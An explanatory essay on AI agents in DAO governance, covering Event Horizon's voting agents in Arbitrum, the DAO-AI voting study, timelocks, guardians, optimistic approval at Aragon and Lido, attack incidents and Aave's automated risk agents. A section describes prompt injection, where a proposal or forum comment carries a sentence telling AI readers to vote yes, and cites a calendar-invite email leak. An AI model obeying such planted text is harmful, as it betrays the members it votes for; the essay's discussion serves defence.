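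In May 2025, when the pool was the 19th-largest delegate, L2BEAT asked the DAO to reconsider the loan. Most of the delegates who explained their votes in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* liked the experiment but objected that the DAO had agreed to bring in more people and had never approved a switch to agents. One delegation, SEEDGov, asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that only 18 people had voted in December. The option to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB won, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update to *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power*.

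The pool itself had backed the cut, with 189 votes for it, 25 for keeping the full amount, three for ending the loan and one abstention. So the agents did not simply vote to keep their power. But they took forum discussions into account, so their votes may reflect the public support that Event Horizon's founder had given the cut.

Several delegates worried that the cut would make it harder to reach a quorum. One abstained because the cut came shortly before a separate vote on lowering the quorum. Within a few months, some people in the DAO had come to rely on the pool's votes to get decisions through.

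With 187 agents sharing 100,000 ARB, the average fell to about 535 ARB, below the 1,000 ARB that Event Horizon had used as the threshold for a meaningful vote. The pool of voters kept growing for a while. Goverland (2025), an app that tracks DAO votes, lists 374 ballots in a November 2025 vote on a member of an Arbitrum council, compared with 384 a month earlier in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation*.

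By the following spring the votes had almost stopped. Goverland lists no ballots for Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) in April, and one for Event Horizon's *[COMPOUND] Delegate Compensation Program (Initial 6-Month Term)* in May. The listing may have missed ballots, or the company may have switched the agents off. If the count is right, that one ballot would have decided the whole pool's vote at Compound.

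This is also a reason to be careful with participation rates. In an application for delegated votes at Uniswap, Event Horizon reports that it has voted in 100% of votes. Such a figure counts the proposals a delegate voted on, not the number of people, or even agents, who contributed to each vote.

| System | What has voted | Voting power | Only announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR's digital twins | Nothing at the time of the announcement | None | A personal AI delegate for each member |
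| Event Horizon in Arbitrum | Up to about 380 agents in 2025; few or no ballots listed in spring 2026 | 7 million ARB, then 100,000 from June 2025 | More than 1,000 agents; a working group on wider use |
| DeGov Agent | One shared delegate, in ENS and Lazy Summer | Not stated | Use by IOTA, another blockchain project |

The working group comes from Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a draft that invited delegates to help design the next stage.

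### Does an agent vote as well as a person?

None of these deployments measured the quality of the votes. Agostino Capponi and colleagues tried to do so with past decisions in *DAO-AI*, an October 2025 paper. They collected 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs: Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. Half of the proposals came from Balancer and Aura.

The agent starts from a proposal on Snapshot, a website where DAOs vote off the blockchain. Its tools gather the proposal's text and options, the votes, the tone of the forum discussion and how the lead changed during the voting. They also collect the price of the DAO's token and the amount of money deposited in its services for the three days before and after a proposal. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, then selects an option and writes a justification. Its instructions are to choose whatever will maximise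 the organisation's long-term growth and to treat the votes so far as only one piece of evidence. The agent doesn't consider any member's preferences, so the test applies more to a shared delegate like DeGov's than to a personal steward.

The main result comes from a replacement test, which compares how often the agent and the average voter it replaced agreed with the final outcome. The agent agreed 92.5% of the time and the average voter 76.6%. The human figure covers only people who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

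Agreeing with the winning side is an odd measure of good voting, though, because it rewards delegates for following the crowd and penalises them for correctly opposing a wasteful grant that passes. The size of the agent's lead also depends heavily on what the agent is compared with.

| Comparison | Agent | Humans or simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average voter with at least five votes | 92.5% | 76.6% |
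| Average over proposals, calculated from the paper's four proposal types | 92.5% | 88% |
| Weighted by voting power | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Always voting yes, on yes-or-no proposals (one reading of the data) | 94% | 87% |
| Contested proposals, where the winner had at most 60% | 54% | Not reported |

The agent leads by 16 percentage points when each person counts equally, whether they have five votes or hundreds. The lead falls to about four points when averaged over proposals and nearly disappears when weighted by voting power.

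Most of the votes were also easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and the median was 99%. The paper doesn't report the share of proposals that passed or a score for a program that always votes yes. In *QOC DAO*, always voting yes outscored all three models.

One of the paper's breakdowns, which divides proposals into "change = yes" and "change = no", may provide the missing pass rate. A note defines these labels by what was proposed, but another breakdown describes the same labels as the direction of the decision. If they record the decision, 2,553 of the 2,951 yes-or-no proposals passed. Always voting yes would then have matched 87% of the results, while the agent matched 94%. The agent would have supported 99% of the proposals that passed and opposed 64% of those that failed.

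On that reading, the agent can tell the two groups apart, which is a better result than the overall agreement suggests. But it failed to oppose 144 of the 398 proposals that members rejected. If the label describes only the content of proposals, the pass rate is unknown, and so is the agent's advantage over approving every proposal.

When the researchers gave the agent only the information available at the start of each vote, agreement fell slightly, to 91.7%, so seeing the votes come in explains little of its success. However, the model's training data may have included some of the older proposals and their results.

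Contested proposals are more informative, and the agent did much worse on them. It matched the outcome in 54% of 156 cases. On the 118 yes-or-no questions among them, it matched 58%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The paper says the agent keeps an advantage over typical voters under stricter conditions, but it gives no human score for these proposals.

Capponi and colleagues also examined whether the token's price rose after the decisions that the agent endorsed. For yes-or-no proposals in the "change = yes" group, the price rose 45.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the DAOs' own decisions. They take this as a sign that the agent's choices make economic sense. However, the agent agreed with the DAOs on 99% of those proposals, so the two figures could hardly have differed.

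Rare harmful proposals barely affect any of these scores. If five in every 1,000 proposals would drain the treasury and members rejected all five, an agent that approved them would lose only half a percentage point of agreement, less than the difference between its results with and without the incoming votes. A useful test would give the agent malicious proposals and count how many it rejected, much as planted payloads can test human reviewers. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might do well on such a test, but high agreement with past votes would not establish that.

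### When many agents make the same mistake

Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 people with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people voting for themselves. The 95% figure is an assumption, and even if it were right, the argument would depend on whether the agents make their mistakes independently of one another.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 members oppose a grant and 400 support it. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of voting the wrong way, about 30 opponents' agents will vote yes by mistake and about 20 supporters' agents will vote no. The vote will be about 590 against and 410 in favour, so the errors nearly cancel out and the majority still wins.

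Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model and that it misunderstands one proposal in 20, reversing every agent's vote on it. Each agent is still 95% accurate, but on that proposal the grant passes by 600 votes to 400. A DAO with 200 proposals a year would get about ten results that its members did not want. The pool's winner-take-all rule makes this worse, because a shared error that sways a small majority of agents redirects all the voting power.

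Event Horizon's records contain both near-unanimous and divided votes. In the DAO of Scroll, another Ethereum-based network, Event Horizon reported that 127 of the pool's 130 ballots supported a new constitution and 160 of 161 supported a technical upgrade. People also vote lopsidedly on popular proposals, as in an earlier vote there, before the switch to agents, when 55 of 59 voters supported a research plan. The October 2025 vote on council pay in Arbitrum split 229 to 123, with 32 abstentions, so the agents evidently don't always vote alike.

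These votes cannot show whether agents agreed because they used the same model or because their members held the same opinion. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same members' preferences to several models and comparing the votes. If the choice of model changed many votes, members would have a good reason to spread their agents across models, though this would help less if the models had similar blind spots.

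### Proposals written to influence the agents

An attacker may be able to cause a shared mistake deliberately. Language models read instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, so a proposal can contain a passage meant to change how a model behaves, which is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might add a sentence to an appendix instructing any AI reader to treat the proposal as routine and vote yes. A person would find the instruction absurd, but it could reach every agent in a pool at once.

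Event Horizon's agents originally used only their member's preferences and the proposal. The company then added forum discussions so that the agents would see criticism as well as the proposer's arguments. This probably improves their votes on honest proposals, but it also lets anyone who can post a comment address the agents directly.

The risk extends beyond voting. ForkLog describes a demonstration in which Eito Miyamura, a developer, got ChatGPT to leak private email after sending its user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. Kannan replied during the same debate that such attacks are a short-term problem that developers would solve fairly quickly. More than a year later, according to FintecDaily, Buterin still listed prompt injection among the new problems with letting agents act on a blockchain, along with agents misreading what users want.

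Some defences can reduce the danger even before a complete solution exists. An agent can check the payload and its simulated effects before it reads any persuasive text, and ordinary software can refer a large transfer to the owner whatever the model recommends. Keeping each agent's preferences private gives an attacker less information, but this protection is only partial because anyone can set up similar agents with invented preferences and try different wordings until one works.

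### Preferences that go out of date

Even an honest agent can vote for goals its owner no longer holds. Someone who joined a DAO hoping for a quick profit may later care more about its long-term survival, but an agent with a standing mandate will keep pursuing the original aim until its owner changes the mandate.

Short questionnaires make this worse because the agent must apply a few answers to subjects the questions never covered. Around the time of Event Horizon's switch, 78 ballots in its Arbitrum pool supported a peer-support programme for new projects. According to Event Horizon's summary, another 12 opposed it because it did not directly serve priorities such as revenue sharing or the token's near-term value. Those members might have voted the same way themselves, or they might have wanted a higher token price without wanting to reject everything that didn't raise it immediately.

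Event Horizon's agents were to report their votes to members, who could correct the agents in conversation at any time. The company would assume that members who kept using an agent were satisfied with it. This assumption is doubtful, since a member who has forgotten about the agent behaves the same way as one who is happy with it.

If an agent's mandate expired every three months unless the member renewed it, forgotten agents would stop voting. Members could also vote on a few proposals before seeing what their agent had chosen. Twenty such votes would reveal only a serious mismatch between one member and their agent, since 18 matches would be consistent with a true match rate of about 70% to 97%. But if 187 members each checked five votes, the pool could estimate its average accuracy to within a few percentage points and test Event Horizon's figure of 95%, which is currently a guess.

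### Making human votes private instead

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin about what is wrong with DAOs but rejects his remedy. In BeTrueCore's own system, which is still at the design stage, people would cast every vote themselves and AI would only read. Zero-knowledge proofs would conceal who voted for what, and encryption would hide the running totals until all votes were opened together at 20:00. Members would then have no leading side to follow and less reason to fear a powerful holder's reaction.

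A private ballot deals with pressure on voters but leaves them with all the work. BeTrueCore expects participants to make seven decisions a day, taking one to two hours in total. Event Horizon offered people much more voting power but attracted only 10 to 15 of them until it removed most of the effort. A private ballot might bring back members who stay away because others can see their votes, but it would do little for those who are busy.

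BeTrueCore would also replace token-based voting power with a weight based on the quality of a person's past ethical judgements. A person or program would have to define and grade that quality, and would gain a lot of influence over the results by doing so.

Secrecy makes it harder to stop one person from voting through many accounts, whether agents or people cast the votes. In a pool where each participant has one vote, a person who opens 100 accounts gets 100 votes. Event Horizon tried to prevent this by tracking internet addresses and reading members' conversations with their agents, and it kept the power to freeze suspicious groups. Buterin's and BeTrueCore's designs would prevent much of that surveillance, so a private pool would need another way to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Ordinary token voting avoids the problem, because splitting 1,000 tokens among 100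 accounts gives the holder no extra votes.

A DAO could adopt the hidden totals without the rest of BeTrueCore's design. They would work with human voters, agents or both, and would prevent an agent from getting a high rate of agreement by following whichever side was ahead.

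## Delays and vetoes between decision and execution

People can still stop a payment that has to wait in a timelock, even when agents wrote the proposal and other agents voted for it. For the $50,000 grant, the timelock delays payment by a couple of days and requires almost no work if nothing is wrong.

### How a timelock works

After a vote passes, someone queues the payload in the timelock contract, which records the payload's hash and the earliest time it can execute. With a two-day delay, a grant queued at noon on Monday cannot be paid out before noon on Wednesday.

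During the delay between a vote and its execution, the money stays in the treasury while people inspect the payload. Madhwal and colleagues describe how members' task changes after the vote, from judging whether the DAO should act to checking that the payload does what they approved and looking for someone who can stop it if it doesn't.

When the delay ends, anyone can trigger the payment, although some DAOs restrict this to listed accounts. Until then, an account with the right to cancel can remove the payment from the queue. If none does, the grant is paid, no matter how many members have complained on the forum.

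A delay protects the treasury only if somebody notices the problem and somebody with the power to cancel acts in time. These are often different people. A researcher who spots a theft in the queue may have to find the people who can cancel it, convince them and wait for them to sign, which uses up part of the delay.

An ordinary vote is usually too slow to cancel a proposal that has already passed. On Uniswap's schedule, a second proposal to undo the first would take 11 days, while anyone could execute the first after two days. Members can withdraw their own deposits during the wait, but that doesn't protect the treasury.

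### Guardians

Many DAOs have a guardian, a small group that can pause operations or cancel queued actions in an emergency. A guardian is usually a multisig, so a few people can respond within hours. Because they don't need the members' agreement, they can also act against the members' wishes.

The harm a guardian could do depends on its powers. A guardian that can only cancel proposals cannot take money, but it can block every payment the members want. Unless the contracts make an exception, it can also cancel a proposal to dismiss it. A guardian that can replace a contract's code could empty the treasury. Madhwal and colleagues therefore judge emergency powers by what the group can affect, what has to happen before it may act, how many people must sign, how long the effect lasts and whether members can review it afterwards.

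An expiry date limits the risk of a guardian that members can't remove. ENS, the naming service, designed a council with the power to veto proposals for two years, after which anyone can call a function that ends that power. It did so because its treasury was growing while the share of delegated tokens was falling, so an attacker might be able to buy control of the DAO for less than its treasury was worth.

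Guardians are most useful when the vote is unreliable. In March 2026, an attacker tried to take over the lending service Moonwell through a governance proposal. According to DL News, the firm Blockful urged the multisig's signers to use a power called the "Break Glass Guardian" to move administrative control out of the attacker's reach. Blockful warned that the attacker might have hidden wallets ready to vote in the last block, when opponents could no longer respond. The signers could use the same power just as effectively against an honest majority, because the contract works the same way whatever their motives.

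### Optimistic approval

A timelock after a vote allows time to object to a decision that members have already approved. Optimistic approval keeps the delay but drops the vote. *Optimistic Dual Governance*, by the DAO software maker Aragon, describes one such design, in which an active group makes proposals and a passive group can object to them.

The DAO lists the multisigs or smaller teams that may make proposals. One of them submits a payload, which enters a timelock and executes after the delay unless members of the main DAO veto it first. For our grant, a software committee on the list could queue the $50,000 payment without a vote.

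Aragon restricts who can propose because members cannot reverse a theft that they fail to notice in time. If any wallet could submit a payload, an attacker could keep trying until members missed one. A list of permitted proposers also gives members someone to hold accountable. Aragon suggests that later versions could use short delays for minor updates and longer ones for important changes.

The design is meant to keep teams working when voters are apathetic, but apathetic members are also unlikely to use a veto. Aragon writes that members keep "final approval" over proposals, which overstates their role, because a proposal passes unless it is vetoed, even if nobody has opened it.

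Lido, a service that pools customers' ether (Ethereum's currency) and stakes it, uses optimistic approval for routine business. Staking commits the ether to help run the network in return for rewards. Holders of a token called LDO govern the service. According to Lido's *Guide to Easy Track*, its DAO used to put minor decisions to a full vote, and these votes often failed because too few holders took part. Under Easy Track, a request passes after 72 hours unless holders of at least 0.5% of all LDO object, so a routine payment can now go through even if no holder reviews it.

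A threshold of 0.5% makes objecting fairly easy. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues measured, roughly one-ninth of the voting power that usually takes part would be enough. A single large holder could also block every request, although the DAO could still take the matter to an ordinary vote. Holders can still object after 72 hours if nobody has executed the request.

Easy Track also restricts what each group can request, which limits the damage if everyone misses a bad request. A company that runs staking computers can request a higher limit only for itself, and only up to the number of signing keys it has submitted. The grants committee can request money for its own programme in four listed tokens.

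### A delay that grows with opposition

For larger changes, Lido keeps the vote and adds a delay of variable length. It calls this dual governance because it involves two groups with different interests. LDO holders vote on changes, but the pooled ether belongs to customers, who receive a token called stETH in return. Lido's *Governance Stack* acknowledges that LDO holders could use their votes to harm these customers.

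An approved change waits for at least three days. If there is no significant opposition, it can execute after a further 24 hours. Customers who object deposit their stETH in a contract that counts it. Once the deposits exceed 1% of all stETH, the contract blocks execution for five to 45 days, depending on the amount deposited. Above 10%, the block lasts until the opponents have withdrawn their ether from Lido, known as a "rage quit".

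Under *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the proposal that set out the design, the delay grows in proportion to the deposits between these thresholds. If the growth is linear, opposition of 5.5% would produce a delay of about 25 days. *LIP-28 Dual Governance* argues that an ordinary fixed timelock doesn't suit staking because conditions change. Withdrawing a large amount of staked ether can take weeks or months, so a delay long enough for everyone to leave would be far too long for an uncontested change.

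Opposition of between 1% and 10% lets customers delay a change but not veto it. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* describes a short period after the delay in which waiting changes can execute even if opposition is still above 1%. Opponents can use the delay to negotiate or leave, but if LDO holders won't give way, the change eventually goes through.

Objecting also ties up opponents' money. They cannot take back their deposit for at least five hours, and once a rage quit begins they cannot take it back at all. Their ether then stays locked for another 60 to 180 days after it leaves the staking system. This makes opposition a credible sign of concern, since few people would lock up savings over a trivial complaint, but it may also deter customers who have a good reason to object and need their money.

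| | Aragon's design | Lido's Easy Track | Lido's dual governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action | Listed teams | Listed committees and operators | LDO holders, by a vote |
| Who can object | Members of the main DAO | LDO holders | stETH holders |
| Delay if nobody objects | Each DAO chooses | 72 hours | Three days, then 24 hours |
| Effect of objections | A veto stops the action | 0.5% of LDO stops it | Over 1% of stETH delays it by 5–45 days; over 10% blocks it until opponents leave |
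| Type | Optimistic approval | Optimistic approval | Prior approval with an added delay |

Lido's members adopted dual governance in June 2025. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025) reports that almost all the votes were in favour but that turnout only just met the quorum. The reform nearly failed because so few members voted, even though it changed the whole system of government.

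Lido's design also has guardians. If four of the seven signers on one committee declare an emergency, five of the seven on another can execute waiting changes or switch dual governance off, which returns sole control to LDO holders. These powers were due to expire on 20 June 2026, but a forum proposal, *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year*, would extend them to June 2027. It cited the growing rate at which AI-assisted tools were finding flaws in working smart contracts, including unexploited ones in Lido's own.

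The argument is reasonable, since a flaw in the delay mechanism could trap customers' money. But new flaws will probably keep turning up, so the same argument will still apply in 2027. An expiry date that members can extend is a weaker limit than ENS's, which takes effect as soon as anyone calls the function.

### How long a delay needs to be

A simple model can show how the length of a delay interacts with the attention people pay to it. The model is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

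Chance of stopping a bad action = a × (1 − e^(−(D − t)/m))

D is the delay, t is the time a veto needs after somebody notices the problem, m is the average time until somebody notices, and a is the chance that those entitled to veto then act. To stop a bad payload, somebody has to notice it in the first D − t hours. If somebody is equally likely to notice it in any hour, the chance that nobody notices it in time is e^(−(D − t)/m). Subtracting this from one gives the chance that somebody does, and multiplying the result by a gives the chance that the payload is vetoed in time. If D is no longer than t, that chance is zero.

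The table assumes that a veto takes 12 hours and that the people entitled to use it act 90% of the time.

| Delay | Average detection time of 6 hours | 24 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 78% | 35% | 9% |
| 48 hours | 90% | 70% | 23% |
| 72 hours | 90% | 83% | 35% |
| 7 days | 90% | 90% | 65% |

When detecting a bad payload takes 24 hours on average, extending the delay from one day to two doubles the chance of stopping it, from about 35% to 70%. A third day adds only 13 percentage points. However long the delay, the chance never exceeds 90%, because the veto holders fail to act one time in ten, whether because they are asleep, undecided or bribed.

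Faster detection can stop more bad payloads than a longer delay. If software that monitors the queue cut the average detection time from 24 hours to six, a one-day delay would stop 78% of bad payloads, more than a two-day delay would stop without the software. A delay also stops fewer bad payloads when vetoes take longer to organise. If members needed 48 hours instead of 12, a 72-hour delay would stop about 57%, down from 83%.

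The model is probably too optimistic about long delays. People are more likely to read a payload when it is new, and later readers may well miss a fault that the first careful reader missed. An attacker can also queue a payload just before a holiday. The model treats every bad payload alike, but some faults become visible only after the code has run.

### Delays in real incidents

A timelock handles a payload the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so the incidents below are relevant even though none of them involved an AI agent.

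#### Beanstalk: no time after the decision

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took control of its governance with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's account, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives a total loss of about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The larger figure probably includes the Beanstalk tokens.

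The attacker had posted the malicious proposal in advance and waited the required 24 hours. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* explains that an emergency function then let anyone with a large enough majority skip the rest of the usual process. The attacker borrowed money, used it to gain that majority, executed the proposal and repaid the loan.

Under the model's assumptions, a 24-hour delay gives about a 35% chance of stopping a bad payload. That figure overstates Beanstalk's protection. During the delay, the proposal had no majority behind it, so members had little reason to treat it as urgent. The votes and the theft then happened in the same transaction, which left no time between decision and execution, and the team could pause the system only after the money had gone.

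A timelock after the vote would have given the team a chance to cancel, if somebody had the power to do so. Fixing each member's voting power before the vote opens, as Uniswap does, would have been better, because tokens borrowed later would have carried no votes.

#### Compound: a delay that held up the repair

In September 2021 the members of Compound, a lending platform, approved Proposal 62, an upgrade to the contract that pays users rewards in its COMP token. The proposal went through the full process, including a timelock, but nobody caught a bug that made the new contract pay some users far too much.

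Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments and that any change needed a seven-day governance process, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. This process delayed the repair, though Blockworks notes that the developers had adopted it partly to keep malicious code from being rushed through.

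Leshner first estimated that at most 280,000 COMP, about $80 million, was at risk. CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M bug fixed but two-day wait remains* later put the figure at 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million. By 3 October users had taken 354,000 COMP and returned 117,000, leaving a loss of about $74 million. The fix, Proposal 64, passed on 7 October but then had to wait two days in the timelock, so it could take effect no sooner than about ten days after the bug appeared. Compound's newsletter confirms that Proposals 62 and 64 passed and that members cancelled Proposal 63.

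In the model's terms, the detection time was longer than the delay, because the fault became obvious only when the contract began paying people. Waiting another day or two before the upgrade might not have helped, but a shorter delay for the repair certainly would have. A guardian with a narrow power to pause rewards could have stopped the losses from growing, though Madhwal and colleagues point out that a pause cannot recover money that has already left.

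#### August 2026: under 48 hours left

In August 2026 the crypto exchange Binance reported that its monitoring had detected a suspicious proposal that would have opened up a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. The DAO let people make proposals with very little voting power. Fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*.

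Binance alerted the project's team and urged it to gather votes against the proposal. It also contacted other exchanges, which suspended deposits of the token to make it harder for a thief to sell. Members voted the proposal down and the DAO lost nothing. Binance hasn't named the project, so the company is the only source for this account, and it has an interest in presenting its security team well.

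The members stopped this proposal with an ordinary vote rather than a veto during a timelock, but the two mechanisms are more alike than they seem. When an attacker holds enough tokens to meet the quorum alone, a proposal passes unless other members vote against it, as under optimistic approval. Members of a DAO with low turnout may believe that proposals require prior approval when, in practice, the DAO relies on somebody objecting.

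#### Other attacks in summer 2026

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven successful takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. The attacker who targeted a token called Token of Power created, passed and executed a proposal in one transaction, so even a watchful member could not have stopped it.

BonkDAO accounts for most of the losses. An attacker spent about $4.4 million on its BONK tokens to meet a 1% quorum, then passed a proposal presented as a reward for people who voted yes, with a payload that moved money out of the treasury. The DAO had no timelock, and the theft immediately followed the vote on 6 July. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) cites the project's estimate of $20 million.

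Blockaid blames the missing timelock, among other weaknesses. But the attacker submitted the proposal around 30 June, so members had roughly six days to read the payload and vote against it. Two more days might have made little difference unless somebody had been watching and a guardian could have cancelled the proposal. Hypernative (2026) describes a similar attack on another project, Reserve, which failed after monitoring software flagged an unfamiliar destination for the money as soon as the proposal appeared. Both firms sell security products, so they have reason to emphasise failures their products address. Still, the contrast between the two attacks fits the model, in which early detection can matter more than an extra day or two of delay.

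### When an AI agent makes the proposals

An agent on Aragon's list of proposers could queue the $50,000 grant itself, and the payment would go out unless members objected. The contracts would work as they do for a human committee, but the members' silence would be weaker evidence that they approved.

In the earlier example, an agent raises the number of payloads from 40 to 200 a month. If members spend the same time reading as before, each payload might wait five times as long for a careful reader, so the average detection time would rise from 24 hours to 120. A 72-hour delay would then stop only 35% of bad payloads, down from 83%. Restoring the 83% rate would take a 13-day delay, nearly as long as the full Uniswap process that the agent was supposed to avoid.

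Suppose that one payload in 100 is harmful. With the original workload, about one in 570 of the payloads that pass without a veto would be harmful. After the fivefold increase, about one in 150 would be. Members could still infer something from the absence of a veto, but much less than when they had time to read everything. People with veto power may also become less willing to use it after seeing hundreds of harmless payloads pass.

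A cap on open requests can keep the workload manageable. Easy Track allows at most 20 at once, so with a 72-hour delay the maximum is about 200 a month. That may be more than the available readers can check, and an agent could take all 20 places and leave none for human committees. A DAO that lists an agent as a proposer should therefore give it a smaller, separate quota.

The quota also helps if an attacker gains control of the agent, because the attacker needs only one bad payload to get through. Suppose members have an 83% chance of stopping each bad payload and the attacker submits ten. If the chances are independent, members stop all ten only about 15% of the time. They would probably do better in practice, because anyone who found one malicious payload would inspect everything else from the same agent.

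Agents are also harder to hold accountable. Aragon's list works partly because its members have reputations to lose, but a language model has nothing at stake. The person or company running the agent does, so the DAO should list that operator by name alongside the agent and remove both if the agent misbehaves.

Software can also check everything in the queue, preferably using a different model from the proposer's. But a monitor that can cancel payments could block sound ones because of false alarms. One compromise, similar to Lido's dual governance, would let the monitor extend the delay once by a few days and leave the decision to cancel to people. A false alarm could then delay a payment but not cancel it by itself.

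*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* suggests a narrower role for optimistic approval, in which agents make "micro-decisions" that humans can override. The paper proposes this to combine an agent's speed with human oversight, but doesn't test it. It also warns that proposals that pass by default may receive too little scrutiny, and says nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people can "pull the plug" in practice.

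The suggestion makes most sense for decisions that people can reverse. If an agent raises a fee slightly and members dislike the result, they can lower it again, though users will have overpaid a little in the meantime. Nobody can override a payment after it has executed, so the human has to stop it during the delay, with the difficulties described above.

Small decisions can also add up. An agent that may pay out $1,000 at a time could send the whole $50,000 in 50 payments, none large enough to attract attention. A monthly spending cap, as used in bounded autonomy, would limit the total even if nobody was watching the queue.

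## Aave's automatic risk changes within fixed limits

In November 2024 Aave, a lending service governed by a DAO, began letting software change some of its risk settings within fixed limits, a form of bounded autonomy. People deposit tokens on Aave to earn interest, and others borrow those tokens by putting up their own as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value relative to the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more than they repaid. This is called liquidation, and it protects depositors at the borrower's expense.

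Aave's contracts apply many settings to each token, including caps on deposits and borrowing, the amount people may borrow against their collateral, the point at which liquidation begins, and the interest rate. Omer Goldberg, chief executive of Chaos Labs, which recommended these settings, told the crypto news outlet Unchained that there were thousands of them to manage across Aave's markets.

Members can change any setting by a vote, but voting is slow. According to TokenLogic's *[ARFC] Governance Framework v2* (2026), the standard process took 19 days before a July 2026 proposal to cut it to 13. (TokenLogic works on the DAO's finances, and an ARFC, or Aave Request for Comment, is a proposal posted for discussion before a vote.) The DAO therefore set up risk stewards, contracts that can change certain settings by a limited amount without a vote. Manual changes had to be signed by both Chaos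 Labs, which chose the new value, and BGD Labs, a developer of Aave's code, which checked it. The automated version needed no signature.

### From a recommendation to a new setting

Suppose deposits of a token on Aave are approaching the supply cap of 1,000. Chaos Labs' computers, which run outside the blockchain, calculate that the cap should be 1,250 and publish this value in a risk oracle, a contract that supplies the blockchain with outside information. The Agent Hub, a contract that manages all the agents on one network, checks that enough time has passed since the last change. A small agent contract, written for this type of setting, then checks the size of the change. If the value passes, the agent contract writes it into Aave. An automation service triggers these steps, so no person has to act.

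Chaos Labs and BGD Labs proposed this arrangement in *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* (2025), and members backed it in a poll that November. The DAO kept control of the hub and could remove any agent. Simpler contracts had done the same job since 2024, using two limits that BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* defines. The first, minDelay, is the cooldown, the minimum time between two changes to the same setting. The second, maxPercentChange, is the largest permitted step. A change passes only if it meets both conditions:

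time since last change ≥ minDelay

|new value − current value| ≤ maximum step

The maximum step can be relative or absolute. A relative limit of 30% allows a supply cap of 1,000 to move anywhere between 700 and 1,300. An absolute limit of 0.5 percentage points allows an interest rate of 3% to move anywhere between 2.5% and 3.5%.

*AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* lists the limits that the DAO carried over to the new system:

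| Setting an agent could change | Largest step | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and borrow caps on seven networks | 30% of the current value | 3 days |
| Borrowing terms for Pendle tokens, which mature on a fixed date | 0.5 percentage points | 3 days |
| Discount used to price Pendle tokens | 1 percentage point | 2 days |
| Interest settings for ether on the Prime market | 0.5 to 5 points, depending on the setting | 1 day |
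| Interest charged when a token is nearly all lent out, on the Core market and the Linea network | 4 percentage points | 8 hours |

In February 2026, the agents used these powers to make 179 changes to Pendle settings and 34 to supply and borrow caps, according to *February 2026*, a monthly report on Aave.

None of these agents is known to be a language model. The first used a simple formula that set an interest rate for ether at Lido's staking reward minus 0.5 percentage points. Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* describes a later one as a function of how long a token has been in heavy demand. Outsiders could not inspect the code, so they had to trust Chaos Labs' description. The limits would work the same way if a language model made the recommendation, so Aave's experience with them is useful beyond this kind of software.

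### Why a cooldown doesn't give people time to object

A cooldown can be confused with a timelock because both may be written as "three days". If an agent recommends a change on Monday, a three-day timelock holds it until Thursday, which leaves time for a veto. With a three-day cooldown, the change takes effect on Monday and the agent cannot make another until Thursday, which slows a series of mistakes but does not prevent the first one.

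BGD Labs deliberately left out a timelock, writing that the system "should be resilient enough without it". As an extra precaution, it agreed to review the manual changes, initially for an estimated one or two months, and it still held one of the two keys when it left Aave in 2026. Nobody held a similar key for the automated changes, so their safety depended on the limits and on whatever checks Chaos Labs ran before publishing a value.

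In return, the DAO got faster changes. Goldberg told Unchained that a change used to take 96 hours on average, because four teams had to write contracts, make a proposal and collect signatures, and that the new process took less than a minute. Goldberg's company was selling the new process, and nobody else appears to have measured it. The older figure is plausible, since an Aave vote on the blockchain takes about five days on the 2026 schedule. But manual stewards had already removed the need for a vote on some settings, so automation accounts for only part of the improvement. The one-minute figure also excludes the time the system takes to detect that a change is needed and the cooldown before it can make another.

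### February 2026: permitted steps in an unexpected direction

In February 2026, an agent that set interest rates on ether stayed within its limits but appeared to depart from the method members had approved. LlamaRisk, another firm the DAO paid for risk advice, reported this in its *Retro* (2026).

When borrowers have taken nearly all of a token, depositors may be unable to withdraw. Aave discourages this by charging more once utilisation, the share of deposits on loan, passes a target. At the time, the target for ether was 92%. The extra charge rises to a maximum called slope2 as utilisation reaches 100%. Slope2 for ether had been fixed at 20%, until the DAO let an agent adjust it from a starting value of 8%. Under the published method, slope2 grows while utilisation is above the target:

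new slope2 = old slope2 × e^(k · φ · Δt)

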